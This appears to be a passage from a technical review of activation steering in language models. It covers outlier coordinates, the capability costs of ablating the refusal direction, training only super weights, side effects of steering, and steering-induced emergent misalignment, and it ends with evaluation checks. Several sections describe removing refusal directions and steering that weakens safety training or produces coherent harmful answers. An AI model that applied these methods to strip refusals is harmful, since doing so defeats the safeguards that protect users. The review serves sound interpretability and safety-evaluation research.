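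The best fixed setting also steers coordinates that aren't outliers. In biology questions, the 500th-largest coordinate has an average magnitude of 1.19, almost the same as the average of 1.17 for all coordinates. Steering only the 100 largest coordinates, which is the closest to a test of outliers alone, did slightly worse on average than steering the whole vector.

Steering only selected coordinates may still have reduced some side effects. On formal logic, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell by 8 points when Roh and colleagues steered with the whole vector and by 2 points when they steered 500 coordinates. But leaving out most of the vector also makes the overall change to the activations smaller, and the MMLU test had no control with randomly chosen coordinates.

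Selected coordinates also gave larger average gains than the whole vector in four other models, again with 50 settings against 10. In Gemma-2-9B, however, the formal logic score fell by 8 points with selected coordinates and 2 with the whole vector. Each subject had its own steering vector, tested only on questions from that subject, so these results don't show whether steering for biology harms performance in law or history. Restricting steering to large coordinates also made it more effective against a model's safety training.

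### Capability costs of a narrower intervention

Stronger evidence that a narrower intervention can do less damage comes from work that doesn't involve activation outliers. Siu and colleagues measured how removing the refusal direction affected general abilities. The broad version removed it from the output of every block before a chosen layer, while the selective version used the smaller sets of blocks and coordinates described earlier. The table shows changes from the original model in percentage points, or in perplexity on a varied collection of text.

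| Model | MMLU, broad | MMLU, selective | GSM8K, broad | GSM8K, selective | Perplexity, broad | Perplexity, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −3.0 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| Phi4-Mini | −22.4 | −2.0 | −28.1 | −1.4 | +2.59 | +0.11 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.7 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

In Phi4-Mini, the broad intervention lowered scores by 22 points on MMLU and 28 on GSM8K, while the selective one lowered each by less than 2 points. The selective version kept about 93% of the effect on refusal, so a weaker intervention alone doesn't explain the smaller drops. In the other three models, neither version lowered scores by more than 3 points, and the selective one did slightly worse than the broad one on GSM8K in two of them.

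The selected coordinates have large weights in the refusal direction, but their activations may not be large. According to the paper's formula, the selection affects only how much of the direction the intervention removes, and the subtraction still changes every coordinate where the direction has any weight. Phi4-Mini's smaller losses therefore probably come mainly from leaving most of the components unchanged.

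Siu and colleagues did not report separately how much capability the model loses from selecting components and from selecting coordinates. Testing the same number of randomly chosen components would show whether these particular components matter or whether changing fewer components is enough.

### Training only the super weights

If a few weights create the massive activations, a developer might try to change a model's behavior by training only those weights. Subramanian and colleagues tried this in July 2026 with two OLMo models and a set of four-choice science questions. For OLMo-1B, the results were:

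| Weights trained | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weights and their neighbors | about 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random positions in the same type of matrix | 4,096 | 64.2% |
| Low-rank update to those matrices | 1.31 million | 68.8% |

OLMo-7B fell from 73.3% to about 26% in the same way, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Training loss went down while perplexity on new text rose sharply, so the models were overfitting.

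The low-rank update used LoRA, a common method that changes a whole matrix through two much smaller ones. It also worked when the researchers applied it only to attention weights, which left the super weights untouched. OLMo-1B reached 66.9% and OLMo-7B reached 77.3%.

It is less clear that the failure is specific to super weights. The paper describes ranking weights by size, but its discussion of limitations says it trained the super weights published by Yu and colleagues. Each OLMo model has only two of those, so most of the 100 or more trained weights were probably large but not super weights. The test with random positions also used only one random seed.

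The size of the changes may also matter. Training changed the selected weights by 8.2% on average, 55 times as much as LoRA changed weights. All the runs used the same learning rate, so smaller changes to the super weights might do less harm. For now, the evidence suggests that adjusting a weight can be a poor way to change a model's behavior even when the model depends on that weight.

### Side effects of ordinary steering

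One risk of steering, even when it doesn't target outliers, is that the vector may not work reliably. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that vectors built from differences of averages move behavior in the wrong direction on 30 to 50% of inputs. A vector that works on average can therefore still have the opposite effect for many users.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that steering would be unreliable in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within each pair of examples pointed in similar directions across pairs, and when the two groups of examples were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can check both before steering. But an outlier dimension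 could distort either check, because one very large coordinate can make unrelated differences look alike.

Steering one behavior also changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviors, one at a time, at five strengths that left the text intact. Another model then scored the responses on 67 behaviors. Steering had a significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

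Some of these side effects involve confidence. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between the two steering vectors can't predict this difference, because it is the same whichever vector is used. Across all pairs, cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

Steering vectors more similar to the refusal direction did not have larger effects on refusals. An outlier coordinate with no weight in the refusal direction may therefore still be unsafe to steer. One reason is that, after normalization, a large push to any coordinate shrinks the rest of the vector, including the part that carries the refusal signal. Several studies cited by Ong and colleagues found that steering toward harmless goals can weaken refusals.

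Steering can also cause much broader misbehavior. Training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed the change in a model's activations from such training and added it, as a vector, to the original model's activations. In all six models tested, the steered version gave coherent harmful answers more often than both the original and the model trained on the unsafe examples. Vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect, so the danger depends on how the vector was built.

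As steering strength increased in Qwen3.5-27B, the share of coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% at the lowest strength to 37% at a moderate one, then fell to 0% at the highest. Only 4 of 313 answers were coherent at the highest strength, so a researcher who tested only that strength could wrongly conclude that the steered model was safe.

### Checks before relying on a steered model

A careful user would start by mean-ablating the outlier dimension, which means replacing its value with its average. If that leaves the behavior unchanged, steering through the dimension could only work by pushing its value outside the usual range or by changing the size of the whole activation vector.

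The next check is to compare steering with a random push, which needs more care for outliers than for ordinary coordinates. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000, the other 4,095 are 1, and steering adds 100 to the large one. After normalization, this shrinks the other coordinates by about 9%. A random push of length 100 moves the vector equally far but shrinks them by only about 0.5%. A random push must have a length of about 458 to change the vector's overall size as much as steering does. Both controls are worth running. If the larger random push has the same effect as steering, the outlier probably has no special role.

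To test how steering affects capabilities, the user should choose the steering strength on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another, which avoids the main problem in the MMLU comparison. The test also needs enough questions. If steering switches 10% of answers between correct and incorrect, the measured change in accuracy has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points with 50 questions and 1 point with 1,000.

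*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering a model toward a persona could make its text incoherent without a matching drop in its scores on knowledge or fluency tests, so someone also has to read the model's answers. The text became incoherent sooner when steering strengthened a trait than when it suppressed one.

Calibration needs to be tested separately, at several steering strengths. *Wired for Overconfidence* tested six combinations of model and dataset and found that calibration error fell at first as steering against overconfidence grew stronger. In most cases, the error was lowest at a moderate strength, then leveled off or rose again.

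A lower calibration error may only mean that steering has shrunk all the logits, which a simple change of temperature can also do. Steering should therefore be compared with a temperature change. It is worth its extra risk only if it does something more, such as making the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests shows how selective the steering is, so an evaluation should measure both. Joad and colleagues found that the refusal rates of their 11 directions were easier to tell apart at moderate steering strengths than at high ones. The evaluation should also count incoherent answers separately from refusals and compliance.

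All these tests should cover several steering strengths, including weak and negative ones. At each strength, the user should record the vector's root mean square before and after steering. This takes very little computation and shows how much the next normalization will shrink or enlarge the coordinates that steering was not meant to change.
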